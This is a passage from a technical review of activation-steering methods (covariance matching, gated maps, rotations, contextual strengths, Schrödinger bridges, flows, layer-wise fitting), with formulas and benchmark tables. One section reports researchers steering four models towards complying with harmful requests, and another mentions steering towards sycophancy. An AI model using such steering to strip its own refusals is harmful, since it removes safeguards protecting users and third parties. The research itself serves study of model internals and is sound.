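All of these maps treat coordinates one at a time, so they cannot change how coordinates vary together. Suppose the source activations have two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, and the target activations have the same means and variances but a correlation of 0.9. If both distributions are Gaussian, each coordinate's quantiles already match, so Linear-AcT finds $w = 1$ and $c = 0$ on both coordinates and leaves the activations unchanged.

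The two sets are still easy to tell apart. The activation $(1, -1)$ is ordinary in the source set but lies about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean of the target set, where the coordinates nearly always rise and fall together. A coordinate-wise affine map with positive $w$ leaves every correlation unchanged. Full quantile maps would not help, because they also work on each coordinate separately.

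Singh and colleagues remove this restriction in MiMiC, the covariance-matching method behind some of their results on toxicity. Among affine maps that give the source activations the mean and covariance of the target, MiMiC is the one that moves them least:

$$T(a) = W(a - \mu_a) + \mu_b, \qquad W = \Sigma_a^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_a^{1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_a^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_a^{-1/2}.$$

Multiplying out confirms that $W\Sigma_a W = \Sigma_b$. With only one coordinate, $W$ is $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$. If both distributions are Gaussian, this is the exact optimal transport map. In the example, $\Sigma_a$ is the identity, so

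$$W = \Sigma_b^{1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.53 \\ 0.53 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix},$$

which moves $(1, -1)$ to about $(0.32, -0.32)$, an unremarkable 1.4 standard deviations from the target mean.

Singh and colleagues' test on biographies suggests that the covariance carries real information. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession was:

| Model | Unsteered | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
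|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Matching the covariance narrowed the gap for all three models and lowered accuracy at recognising professions by at most 1.6 points. It also broke up clusters that a mean shift left partly intact. Afterwards, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is the level expected by chance. But in a similar test on tweets in two dialects of English, matching only the means worked just as well.

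$W$ is hard to estimate because it has $2{,}304^2$, or 5.3 million, entries at each of Gemma2-2B's normalisation steps, compared with 4,608 parameters for Linear-AcT. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ examples has rank at most $n-1$, so with a few hundred sentences $\Sigma_a$ has no inverse and the formula fails without some correction. Singh and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by steering only the last layer, and for the biographies they first reduced Llama's activations to 768 dimensions.

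### Predicting a map for a new concept

Each of these methods needs a new fit for every concept, which can take minutes. *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate small network, called a hypernetwork, to predict $w$ and $c$ for every steered coordinate from a description of the concept. The paper applies it to image generators, where a concept might be "Van Gogh style" or "underwater".

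The description first passes through CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as vectors in a shared space. The hypernetwork turns the CLIP vector into the parameters of the maps. During training, the image generator runs with these maps on neutral prompts. The loss is the sum of the one-dimensional Wasserstein distances between the resulting activations and those from prompts that contain the concept. Training changes only the hypernetwork's weights. Maiorca and colleagues use the average absolute distance between sorted values instead of the squared distance because it produced the concept more strongly.

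The HyperTransport experiments used 610 concepts with 32 prompts each for training and 167 other concepts for testing. Two scores based on CLIP measured how well the images matched the concept and how well they still matched the original prompt. On DMD2, one of two generators tested, HyperTransport scored 0.280 for the concept and 0.416 for the prompt. LinEAS, which trained from scratch on every test concept, scored 0.278 and 0.431. HyperTransport took 0.26 seconds for a new concept, while LinEAS took 936 seconds.

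HyperTransport first needs about 64 GPU-hours of training. Fitting LinEAS to all 610 training concepts would take about 170 GPU-hours, so HyperTransport saves compute only beyond roughly 230 concepts. For someone who wants ten styles, fitting ten separate maps is the better choice.

Because CLIP places images in the same space as text, a user can also supply a reference picture. A hypernetwork trained only on text scored about as well with pictures as with text. A hypernetwork trained on pictures produced the concept strongly when given text descriptions, but its score for matching the prompt fell to 0.237.

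Maiorca and colleagues also asked 19 people to compare images made with HyperTransport to images made by adding the concept to the prompt. People preferred HyperTransport's image for showing the concept in 95 comparisons, preferred the other image in 40, and had no preference in 150. They judged HyperTransport's images faithful to the original prompt less often (42% against 55%).

The method applies each affine map identically at every position in the image, so it suits changes to style or colour palette but not edits to one object. Both generators produce an image in a single step. A fixed map may not suit a generator that takes many steps, because the activations change from step to step. The map for a concept will also be poor if CLIP represents that concept poorly.

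### Does matching the spread help?

For toxicity, the 2024 tests give little reason to prefer Linear-AcT to a mean shift. Both worked best at full strength, and Rodríguez and colleagues report the best site for each:

| Model and map | Toxicity rate | Toxic according to Llama 3 | Wikipedia perplexity | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
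| Mean shift | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |
| Affine map | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3% |
| Mean shift | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7% |
| Affine map | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5% |

The toxicity rates are indistinguishable, since repeated runs of the same method vary by 0.2 to 0.4 points. On Gemma2-2B, the affine map raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.81, while the mean shift raised it by only 0.23. The affine map did better only on diversity. Its completions were slightly less similar to one another, with a self-similarity score of 0.134, compared with 0.140 for the mean shift and 0.130 without steering.

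The affine map did slightly better than the mean shift on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on Gemma2-2B rose from 21.05% to 26.00% with the affine map and to 25.07% with the mean shift. On Llama3-8B, it rose from 25.46% to 33.22% with the affine map and to 32.88% with the mean shift. The affine map's advantage was about 8 of the 817 questions on Gemma2-2B and about 3 on Llama3-8B. MMLU scores were marginally lower with the affine map on both models.

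The figures above come from steering the normalisation steps. Steering Llama3-8B's MLP outputs instead gave similar TruthfulQA scores, 26.41% with the affine map and 26.17% with the mean shift. But the affine map lowered MMLU to 60.98%, compared with 65.01% for the mean shift, and its MMLU results varied widely between runs. This suggests that the affine map's extra parameter can do harm when the steering site is badly chosen.

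Rodríguez and colleagues' best argument for using the affine map on language models comes from their experiments on inducing concepts. They steered Gemma2-2B towards seven subjects, including football, clouds and books, and generated 500 sentences at each strength $\lambda$. With the affine map, the subject appeared most often at $\lambda \approx 1$, in a median of 87% of sentences. With the mean shift, it appeared most often at $\lambda \approx 2.5$. They conclude that the mean shift is a poorer approximation to optimal transport.

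Linear-AcT's peak at $\lambda = 1$ means users don't have to search for the best strength, but it is weaker evidence that the affine map steers better. At $\lambda = 2.5$, an affine map with $w$ around 0.6 removes the differences between activations, so Linear-AcT would probably peak early even if the model could benefit from a stronger intervention. Inference-time intervention, which adds a constant vector, gave about the same concept presence and fluency as Linear-AcT once its strength was set to about 5.

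Image generators provide a more convincing case. As baselines for HyperTransport, Maiorca and colleagues fitted both contrastive activation addition and Linear-AcT to the 167 test concepts, at the same sites and at $\lambda = 1$:

| Generator and map | Match to concept | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2, unsteered | 0.204 | 0.467 |
| Mean shift | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Affine map | 0.322 | 0.355 |
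| Nitro-1-PixArt, unsteered | 0.213 | 0.440 |
| Mean shift | 0.254 | 0.334 |
| Affine map | 0.265 | 0.391 |

The affine map scores higher than the mean shift on both measures with both generators. Changing the mean shift's strength probably wouldn't close the gap on both measures, because a stronger shift usually adds more of the concept but preserves less of the prompt, and a weaker one does the opposite. The scores come from CLIP, which doesn't always match human judgement, but the methods use the same prompts and generators, so the ranking should be fairly reliable.

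It is unclear why the spread should matter more for images than for language. A visual style may make images much more alike, so that the target distribution is far narrower than the source. Toxic and polite comments both cover many subjects, so their spreads may differ less. The spread used in the language maps may also be wrong, because it is estimated from sentence averages but applied to single tokens.

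In Singh and colleagues' experiments, MiMiC suppressed toxic continuations more than a mean shift did, which suggests that matching more than the mean helps. But MiMiC also raised perplexity more, to 30.7 instead of 28.0, and they did not test whether a stronger mean shift would have suppressed toxicity as much at the same perplexity. MiMiC also changes the variances and correlations together, so its advantage could come entirely from the correlations, which Linear-AcT does not change.

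## Maps that respond to the individual input

The maps described so far treat every input as if it came from the source set. A toxicity map therefore also acts on recipes, computer code and replies that were already polite, and a shift that moves toxic activations to the target region moves polite ones past it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. To stop a model from writing about bananas, they added the difference in mean activations between 32 sentences about bananas and 32 refusals. When they gave the steered model the opening of a fairy tale about an old man with two sons, it continued with instructions for creating a "User" class in a computer program.

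Tokens within one response also need different amounts of steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared activations for the same responses with and without a preceding steering prompt. A prompt that made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a constant shift changes them equally at every token.

Several remedies keep a single direction $v$ and let the distance depend on the activation:

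$$T(a) = a + \alpha(a)\, v.$$

A constant shift has $\alpha(a) = \lambda$.

### Setting the component along a direction

If $v$ has length 1, the component of $a$ along $v$ is $v^\top a$. A projection sets it to a chosen value $c$:

$$T(a) = a + (c - v^\top a)\, v.$$

Suppose toxic activations average 0 along $v$, polite ones average 2, and $c = 2$. The projection moves an activation at 0 by 2 and one at 1.5 by 0.5, and it leaves one at 2 unchanged. Setting $c = 0$ removes the component along $v$, which researchers call directional ablation.

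Fitting is trivial, since $v$ can be the normalised difference of means and $c$ the average target position along it. The intervention gives the component along $v$ the same value at every token, which assumes that the component carries nothing except the behaviour. If $c = 2$, an activation at 5 moves back to 2, whatever the reason it was at 5. Heyman and Vandeputte object that prompting doesn't make the component uniform across tokens.

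The ordinary projection is the shortest move that reaches $c$, but some short moves may disturb the model more than others. Let a symmetric positive definite matrix $M$ set the price of a change $\delta$, and minimise

$$\delta^\top M \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top(a + \delta) = c.$$

With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, the minimum satisfies $M\delta = \mu v$, so $\delta = \mu M^{-1}v$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\mu = (c - v^\top a)/(v^\top M^{-1}v)$, and therefore

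$$\delta = \frac{(c - v^\top a)\, M^{-1}v}{v^\top M^{-1} v}.$$

With $M = \mathbf{I}$, this is the ordinary projection. For any other $M$, the distance moved still depends on the input, but the direction $M^{-1}v$ is the same for every input. If $v$ is the difference of means and $M$ is the two sets' shared covariance, that direction is the normal of the best linear classifier.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose $M = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, the second moment of the activations on general text, to limit changes to other features. If the model represents these features as directions $f$, steering changes each one by $f^\top\delta$, and the average squared change is $\delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]\, \delta$. Nobody has a full list of the features, so they use $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$. This choice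 penalizes changes most along directions in which activations are usually large.

Using the covariance as $M$ can produce a less typical activation than the ordinary projection does. Take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and move the activation $(0,0)$ so that its first coordinate becomes 1. The ordinary projection gives $(1, 0)$, at a weighted squared distance of 1 from the original activation. The weighted projection gives $(1, -0.9)$, at a weighted squared distance of only 0.19. But the two coordinates nearly always rise and fall together, so $(1, -0.9)$ is less typical: it lies 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.3 for $(1, 0)$. Using the inverse of the covariance as $M$ would instead give $(1, 0.9)$, one standard deviation from the mean. Nguyen and colleagues' weighting makes sense if later layers are mostly insensitive to directions in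 which activations vary little. Venkatesh and Kurapath needed the same assumption and hadn't checked it.

Unlike the formula above, COAST, the method that Nguyen and colleagues test, also preserves the activation's length. It scales $a$ and $v$ to length 1 and looks for the point on the sphere that has a chosen cosine similarity with $v$ and requires the smallest change to $a$, as measured using $M$. This problem has no simple closed-form solution, so COAST first rotates $a$ directly towards $v$ until it reaches the chosen similarity, then takes small gradient steps among the points with that similarity. If $M = \mathbf{I}$, the rotated point is already the solution, and COAST reduces to spherical interpolation (Slerp).

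They steered four models towards complying with harmful requests and tracked accuracy on six 100-question benchmarks. COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than Activation Addition at the same success rate. Only the comparison with Slerp isolates the weighting, however. These are averages over the whole range of steering strengths:

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
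|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The weighting made a two-point difference in success on Llama-3.2-3B and almost none elsewhere, so most of the advantage over Activation Addition must come from rotating the activation instead of adding to it. Nguyen and colleagues also report that $\delta^\top M\delta$ correlates with lost accuracy on all six benchmarks, with an absolute value above 0.9. But their data points come from different steering strengths, so almost any measure of how far the activation moved would probably correlate strongly too.

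### Rotations

Slerp turns each activation in its own plane, the one that contains $a$ and $v$. Angular Steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, uses one fixed plane for all inputs. According to Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, the first axis of the plane, $b_1$, is a normalised difference of means, taken from the layer whose difference agrees best with those of the other layers. The second, $b_2$, is the first principal component of the differences at all layers, made perpendicular to $b_1$. If $p$ is the part of $a$ that lies in the plane, Angular Steering computes

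$$T(a) = a - p + \|p\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2),$$

which turns every activation *to* the angle $\theta$. Dang and Ngo's own method, Selective Steering, turns every activation *by* the angle $\theta$, with $R_\theta$ the rotation within the plane:

$$T(a) = a - p + R_\theta\, p.$$

The first formula, as Dang and Ngo write it, preserves the activation's length. This follows from Pythagoras, because $a - p$ is perpendicular to the plane and the new part within the plane is as long as $p$. For example, if the plane is the first two coordinates, turning $a = (3, 4, 12)$ to $\theta = 0$ gives $(5, 0, 12)$, and both vectors have length 13. Dang and Ngo claim to prove that the formula changes the length, and they blame this for the incoherent text that Angular Steering produces in small models. They treat $\theta = 0$ as the case in which nothing should move, but in this formula setting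 $\theta = 0$ turns the part within the plane to $b_1$.

The two formulas treat inputs that already behave well differently. Turning *to* an angle leaves an activation unchanged if it is already at that angle, much like a projection, while turning *by* a fixed angle moves it past the target angle and over-steers it, just as a constant shift does.

Even so, Selective Steering did better in the experiments. Dang and Ngo tried 36 angles on eight models. Output perplexity never exceeded 2 with Selective Steering, but it often did with both versions of Angular Steering, particularly in small models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Selective Steering succeeded on 74% of test prompts, against 13% and 39% for the two Angular Steering versions. Since length can't explain the difference, a likely explanation is that Selective Steering steers only selected layers.

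A fixed plane also limits how closely steering can align an activation with $b_1$. In the example, only 5 of the 13 units of length lie in the plane, so no angle can raise the cosine with $b_1$ above $5/13 \approx 0.38$. Slerp can reach any cosine. The fixed plane's limit may be why Nguyen and colleagues found that Angular Steering preserved the abilities of Gemma-2-9B but succeeded less than 10% of the time.

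### Gates that vary the strength

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues leave the map alone and add a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that decides how much of the map to apply to each token:

$$T_{\text{gated}}(a) = (1 - g(a))\, a + g(a)\, T(a), \qquad g(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^\top a + \beta)}}.$$

The method, DSAS, works with any map $T$. The gate is a logistic classifier at each layer that estimates how likely the activation is to come from the source set. Training it requires a third set of inputs, the control set, which holds neutral text that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, the control set can be more non-toxic text like the target set. For bananas, it needs to include text other than refusals, because the target set consists of refusals and a gate that spares only those would steer everything else.

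The DSAS classifier trains on sentence averages, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, but it scores single tokens. Linear-AcT has the same mismatch. DSAS also assumes that a linear boundary separates source from control activations. If the classifier is no better than chance, the gate stays near 0.5 for every token and the method falls back to uniform steering.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted maps and gates on 32 sentences per set and measured the share of toxic completions. For each method, the table shows results at the strength that gives the least toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

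| Map | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same, gated | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| The same, gated | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| The same, gated | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| LinEAS and gate trained together | 6.1% | 0.9% | 14.8% |

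The gate helps in all nine comparisons. It leaves neutral text almost unchanged, so the operator can increase the strength further before perplexity and MMLU scores worsen. The banana map had turned the fairy tale into programming advice. With the gate and twice the strength, the model wrote about an old man who had many children and loved them very much. In an image generator, a gated map blurred pictures of bananas and mostly left other pictures unchanged, though it usually blurred the whole picture and not just the fruit.

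The last row of the table needed a second loss. Nothing in the LinEAS objective rewards restraint, so when the researchers trained the gates along with the maps, the gates drifted to about 1 for every input. They therefore added the average squared change that steering causes in the control activations:

$$L = L_{\text{match}} + \gamma\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\hat a^i_{\text{control}} - a^i_{\text{control}}\|^2,$$

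with $\gamma = 1$. The joint version was the best of all on Gemma but worse than the separately trained gate on both Qwen models.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength take any value, including negative ones:

$$T(a) = a + (s^\top a + s_0)\, v.$$

This map is a constant shift when $s = 0$ and the ordinary projection when $s = -v$ and $s_0 = c$. The method, CLAS, first gets $v$ at each layer from at most 200 labelled prompts. It then uses ten prompts paired with model answers to adjust $s$ and $s_0$ until the steered model assigns those answers a high probability. The supervision for $s$ and $s_0$ is therefore the text the model should write, not the distance between two sets of activations.

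With the same steering vectors, CLAS averaged 86.5% accuracy over 11 tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 65.1% for a well-tuned fixed strength. On Llama-3.2-1B, it averaged 58.9%, compared with 51.3%. The gain varied widely by task, from 34 points for step-by-step arithmetic and 22 for translation to close to zero for positive sentiment and refusals. It was negative for pompous vocabulary, where a fixed strength is evidently enough. With one vector per layer, CLAS could also make one field of a structured reply positive and another negative.

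In the same tests, DSAS did about as well as steering with a fixed strength. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to its gate, which learns when to steer but not how strongly. Another, simpler explanation is that every prompt in these tests calls for the target behaviour, so the gate has no neutral inputs to protect. The gate does help in the toxicity experiments, which measure the effect on neutral text.

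When Hsu and colleagues replaced $v$ with a random direction at every layer, CLAS still scored 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, higher than a fixed strength with a proper steering vector. A fixed strength along random directions scored 32.0%. The learned strengths evidently account for much of CLAS's performance, so its success is weak evidence that $v$ represents the behaviour.

Heyman and Vandeputte use a similar formula, with a strength that can't fall below zero, and train it to reproduce the activations that a steering prompt causes. They report better results than existing steering methods on three benchmarks. The approach requires a prompt that already works.

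### A bridge between the two sample sets

The methods above use the source and target samples only for fitting. COBRAS, introduced in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the samples and computes a new direction for each activation from the samples near it. Like COAST, it works on the sphere and restores the activation's original length afterwards. This assumes that activations within a layer have similar lengths, which looks reasonable for the models tested, where the standard deviation of the lengths within a layer was typically 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean.

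The theory behind it is the Schrödinger bridge. Imagine source activations wandering at random over the sphere. The bridge is the random motion that turns the source distribution into the target distribution while departing as little as possible from aimless wandering. To fit it on samples, COBRAS starts with a weight for every pair,

$$Q_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(a^i, b^j)^2}{2\varepsilon}\right),$$

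where $d$ is the distance along the sphere, so that close pairs get more weight. It then looks for multipliers $\varphi_i$ and $\psi_j$, the potentials, such that in the matrix

$$P_{ij} = \varphi_i\, \psi_j\, Q_{ij}$$

every source sample has the same total weight and so does every target sample. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows, then the columns, and repeating until both totals are right. A target sample far from all the source samples ends up with a large $\psi_j$, since its column must reach the same total from small entries. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the weight concentrates on the cheapest pairing and the bridge approaches ordinary optimal transport.

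During generation, COBRAS takes the average direction from the current activation towards the target samples and subtracts the average direction towards the source samples. Nearby samples get more weight, and the potentials adjust these weights. COBRAS moves the activation a small distance in the resulting direction, recomputes the direction, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The total distance is smaller if the activation already points towards the target mean.

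It shrinks further, possibly to zero, if the prompt looks unfamiliar. COBRAS gives each prompt a score that is high when few source or target samples lie nearby, again weighting the samples by their potentials. It compares this score with those of a reference set of ordinary prompts for the task. If $r$ is the share of reference prompts with a lower score, it multiplies the steering distance by

$$g = \min\!\left(1, \frac{1-r}{1-p}\right).$$

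With $p = 0.9$, a prompt stranger than 95% of the reference prompts gets half-strength steering, and one stranger than all of them gets none. About a tenth of ordinary prompts will also get weaker steering at this setting. COBRAS computes $g$ once, at the end of the prompt, and uses it for the whole response.

The table gives the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones on TruthfulQA. ODESteer, an earlier method, moves activations in several steps, and SphericalSteer rotates them.

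| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.1% | 36.9% | 43.0% | 64.8% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 37.9% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 67.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 40.0% | 42.7% | 51.0% | 67.0% |
| ODESteer | 32.1% | 65.2% | 62.5% | 69.2% |
| SphericalSteer | 37.7% | 60.8% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
| COBRAS | 40.3% | 66.4% | 68.1% | 69.7% |

COBRAS ranked first on every model, but only its lead on Llama was clearly larger than the variation between runs. On Llama, truthful answers rose from 45.1% to 82.8%, while informative ones fell from 97.6% to 84.9%. COBRAS also had the lowest toxicity on three of the four models. On Falcon, contrastive activation addition had lower toxicity, but its perplexity was 76, compared with 15 for COBRAS.

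The rule for unfamiliar prompts seems to me the more useful part of the work. After fitting on TruthfulQA, Dalili and colleagues tested the models on MMLU and school mathematics problems. Several other methods lost much accuracy there, while COBRAS stayed close to the unsteered models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also added a simpler gate to COBRAS and three other methods. This gate uses only the distance from the prompt to its nearest source samples. All four methods then kept roughly their unsteered accuracy on MMLU and mathematics, so most of the protection doesn't depend on the bridge. They lost 1.8 to 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. With this common gate, COBRAS led SphericalSteer by 1.9 points.

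### Flows conditioned on a description

A flow moves an activation along a path by following a velocity field, a function that gives a direction and speed at every point. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train one field for all concepts and pass it a written description of the concept. Their method, FLAS, approximates the path in $N$ steps:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \frac{\lambda}{N}\, u\!\left(a_k, \tfrac{k\lambda}{N}, \text{description}\right).$$

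If $u$ always returns the same vector $v$, this reduces to $a + \lambda v$. In FLAS, $u$ is a small transformer block that takes both the activations and the description as input. FLAS has no source set. It trains $u$ to make the steered model produce responses that show a concept, using a random strength each time so that users can vary $\lambda$ later. A penalty keeps different concepts from producing similar directions.

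AxBench is a benchmark with thousands of concepts. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. With Gemma-2-2B and concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.015, while HyperSteer, which predicts a single vector from the description, scored 0.608. FLAS scored 0.837 with one step instead of three, so it kept more than half of its lead over HyperSteer without the extra steps. Jin and colleagues take the difference between one step and three as evidence that good steering requires curved paths. But three steps also mean three passes through the block, and the extra computation could explain some of the gain.

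In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a field that turns random noise into activations matching a description. Each training point $a_t = (1-t)z + ta$ mixes a noise vector $z$ with a real activation $a$, with $t$ drawn between 0 and 1, and the field learns to predict the velocity $a - z$. To steer, UniSteer runs an activation backwards from $t = 1$ to $t = 1 - \lambda$ under a description of the source behaviour, then forwards again under a description of the target behaviour.

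In a simple case one can work out the result exactly. If source and target activations both follow bell curves with variance 1 and means $m_a$ and $m_b$, and the field is perfect, then with $\tau = 1 - \lambda$

$$T(a) = a + \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + (1-\tau)^2}}\right)(m_b - m_a).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is a shift by the difference of means, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 29% of that shift. The flow can improve on a shift only when the distributions differ in more complicated ways. The formula also shows that a flow can over-steer. Because the user supplies the source description, an activation already at $m_b$ still moves by $m_b - m_a$ at $\lambda = 1$.

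Shi and colleagues report that their method produced the strongest expression of traits such as sycophancy on all three models they tested. They averaged only the responses above a coherence threshold, so a method could often produce nonsense without lowering its score.

### What the flexibility costs

| Method | Data for fitting | Numbers trained | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS gate | 32 source and 32 control sentences | 6 per layer | About two operations per coordinate |
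| CLAS | Up to 200 labelled prompts and 10 answers per task | One per coordinate at each layer, plus one | One extra dot product per layer |
| COBRAS | Source and target samples, plus reference prompts | One potential per sample | 32% slower generation |
| FLAS | Responses for 16,000 concepts | 98 million (Gemma-2-2B) or 255 million (Gemma-2-9B) | Three passes through an extra block |

UniSteer needs about 270,000 examples and a separate flow for each language model. As with HyperTransport, the training effort is shared across many concepts, which doesn't help someone who wants to suppress only one behaviour. COBRAS doesn't train a network, but it has to store its samples and compare activations with them at every step. Using a quarter of the samples and two steps reduces the slowdown to 7%, but lowers the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points. CLAS saves time overall because it doesn't have to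 search for a strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, tuning took 195 seconds for CLAS and 3,910 seconds for the fixed strength.

Even the smallest of these methods can overfit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues first reduce the activations to five principal components, which makes it harder for the gate to separate its 64 training sentences by chance differences and leaves it with only six numbers per layer. CLAS has no such protection, and on Llama-3.1-8B it fits about 131,000 numbers to ten answers. It still did well on new prompts, but these came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the results don't show how well the learned strengths work on other kinds of text.

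The field in FLAS could memorise its training concepts. Scores were only slightly higher on familiar concepts than on new ones with Gemma-2-2B (1.025 against 1.015), but the gap was larger with Gemma-2-9B (1.185 against 1.113), where the block is also larger. Scores on new concepts were still rising at 16,000 training concepts, which was all Jin and colleagues had.

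## Fitting maps at several layers: separately, in sequence or jointly

A map at one layer changes the input to every layer after it. Anyone steering at several layers therefore has to decide whether to fit the later maps to activations from the original model or from the model with the earlier maps applied.

### A two-layer example

Suppose a model has two layers, each with a one-coordinate activation. At layer 1, the source mean is 0 and the target mean is 1. Layer 2 doubles its input, so without steering, the source mean at layer 2 is 0 and the target mean is 2.

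Fitting each map separately on the unsteered model gives a shift of 1 at layer 1 and a shift of 2 at layer 2. When both maps are applied, the first shift moves the source mean from 0 to 1, layer 2 doubles it to 2, and the second shift raises it to 4. This overshoots the target of 2 because the second shift corrects for a gap that the first had already closed.

Sequential estimation fits the layer 1 map and applies it before fitting the layer 2 map. The source mean at layer 2 is then 2, the same as the target mean, so the second shift is 0.

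The overshoot can grow with depth. Let $g_\ell$ be the gap between the means at layer $\ell$ in the unsteered model, and suppose layer $\ell$ multiplies its input by $s_\ell$. Separately fitted shifts then move the source mean by

$$S_\ell = s_\ell\, S_{\ell-1} + g_\ell,$$

when a movement of $g_\ell$ would have been enough. If the blocks of a residual stream simply pass the gap along, so that every $s_\ell$ is 1 and every $g_\ell$ is the same, the total movement after 28 layers is 28 times the gap.

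Tuning the strength can partly hide this. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the two separate shifts bring the source mean to 2 at layer 2 but leave it at 0.5 at layer 1.

Separate estimation has practical advantages, since it takes a single run of the model and each map still makes sense without the others. Sequential maps only work as a set. Without the layer 1 map, for example, the layer 2 shift of 0 does nothing.

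### Sequential fitting in AcT

Rodríguez and colleagues fit both Linear-AcT and their mean shift in sequence. They fit the map at the first site, run the sentences again with that map applied, fit the map at the next site, and continue through the model. By their count, this takes about twice as much computation as separate estimation, because each segment of the network runs once to supply activations for the fit and again to pass on the steered result.

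Their formal definition differs from the sequential estimation in the example, because it passes the target samples through the earlier maps too:

$$a_{\ell+1} = f_{\ell+1}(T_\ell(a_\ell)), \qquad b_{\ell+1} = f_{\ell+1}(T_\ell(b_\ell)).$$

In the example, this removes the correction entirely. The first shift moves the target mean from 1 to 2, and layer 2 doubles it to 4. The source mean is 2 after layer 2, so the second shift is 2 and the source ends at 4, as with separate estimation. An affine map with scale $w$ at layer 1 would shrink the gap first, and the source would end at $2 + 2w$, or 3.2 if $w = 0.6$. Either way, the maps are now fitted to something other than the activations that polite text produces in the unmodified model.

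The experiments may have used code that differs from the printed definition. But in their later work on LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues write that the procedure recomputes all the activation distributions with the earlier map applied, which agrees with the definition.

The ablation compares the two kinds of estimation on toxicity:

| Model and site | Map | Toxicity, separate | Toxicity, sequential | Wikipedia perplexity, separate | Wikipedia perplexity, sequential |
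|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, attention | Mean shift | 1.12% | 1.06% | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B, attention | Affine | 0.97% | 0.90% | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalisation | Mean shift | 0.62% | 0.54% | 14.11 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalisation | Affine | 0.65% | 0.56% | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | Mean shift | 1.40% | 1.38% | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | Affine | 1.38% | 1.35% | 9.38 | 9.56 |

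Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that sequential estimation conditions the model more effectively. But the toxicity differences are all below 0.1 points, and the standard deviations between runs are mostly 0.2 to 0.4. The comparison for the affine map at Gemma's normalisation steps is also between results at different strengths, 0.9 and 1.

All six differences are in the same direction, and the Llama 3 judge's scores also differ in that direction in five of the six cases. The largest drop in those scores is from 6.73% to 5.60%, for the mean shift on Llama3-8B. But perplexity rises in all six cases. A slightly stronger intervention would produce the same pattern, so I don't think the ablation shows that sequential maps are better for the same increase in perplexity.

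It is also odd, given the two-layer example, that the separate maps steer slightly *less*. One reason may be that these maps act on a module's output before it joins the residual stream. An earlier map changes that output only to the extent that the module responds to the changed stream, so most of the gap at one site doesn't carry over to the next, and there is little double counting to correct.

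### Shifts at every layer of the residual stream

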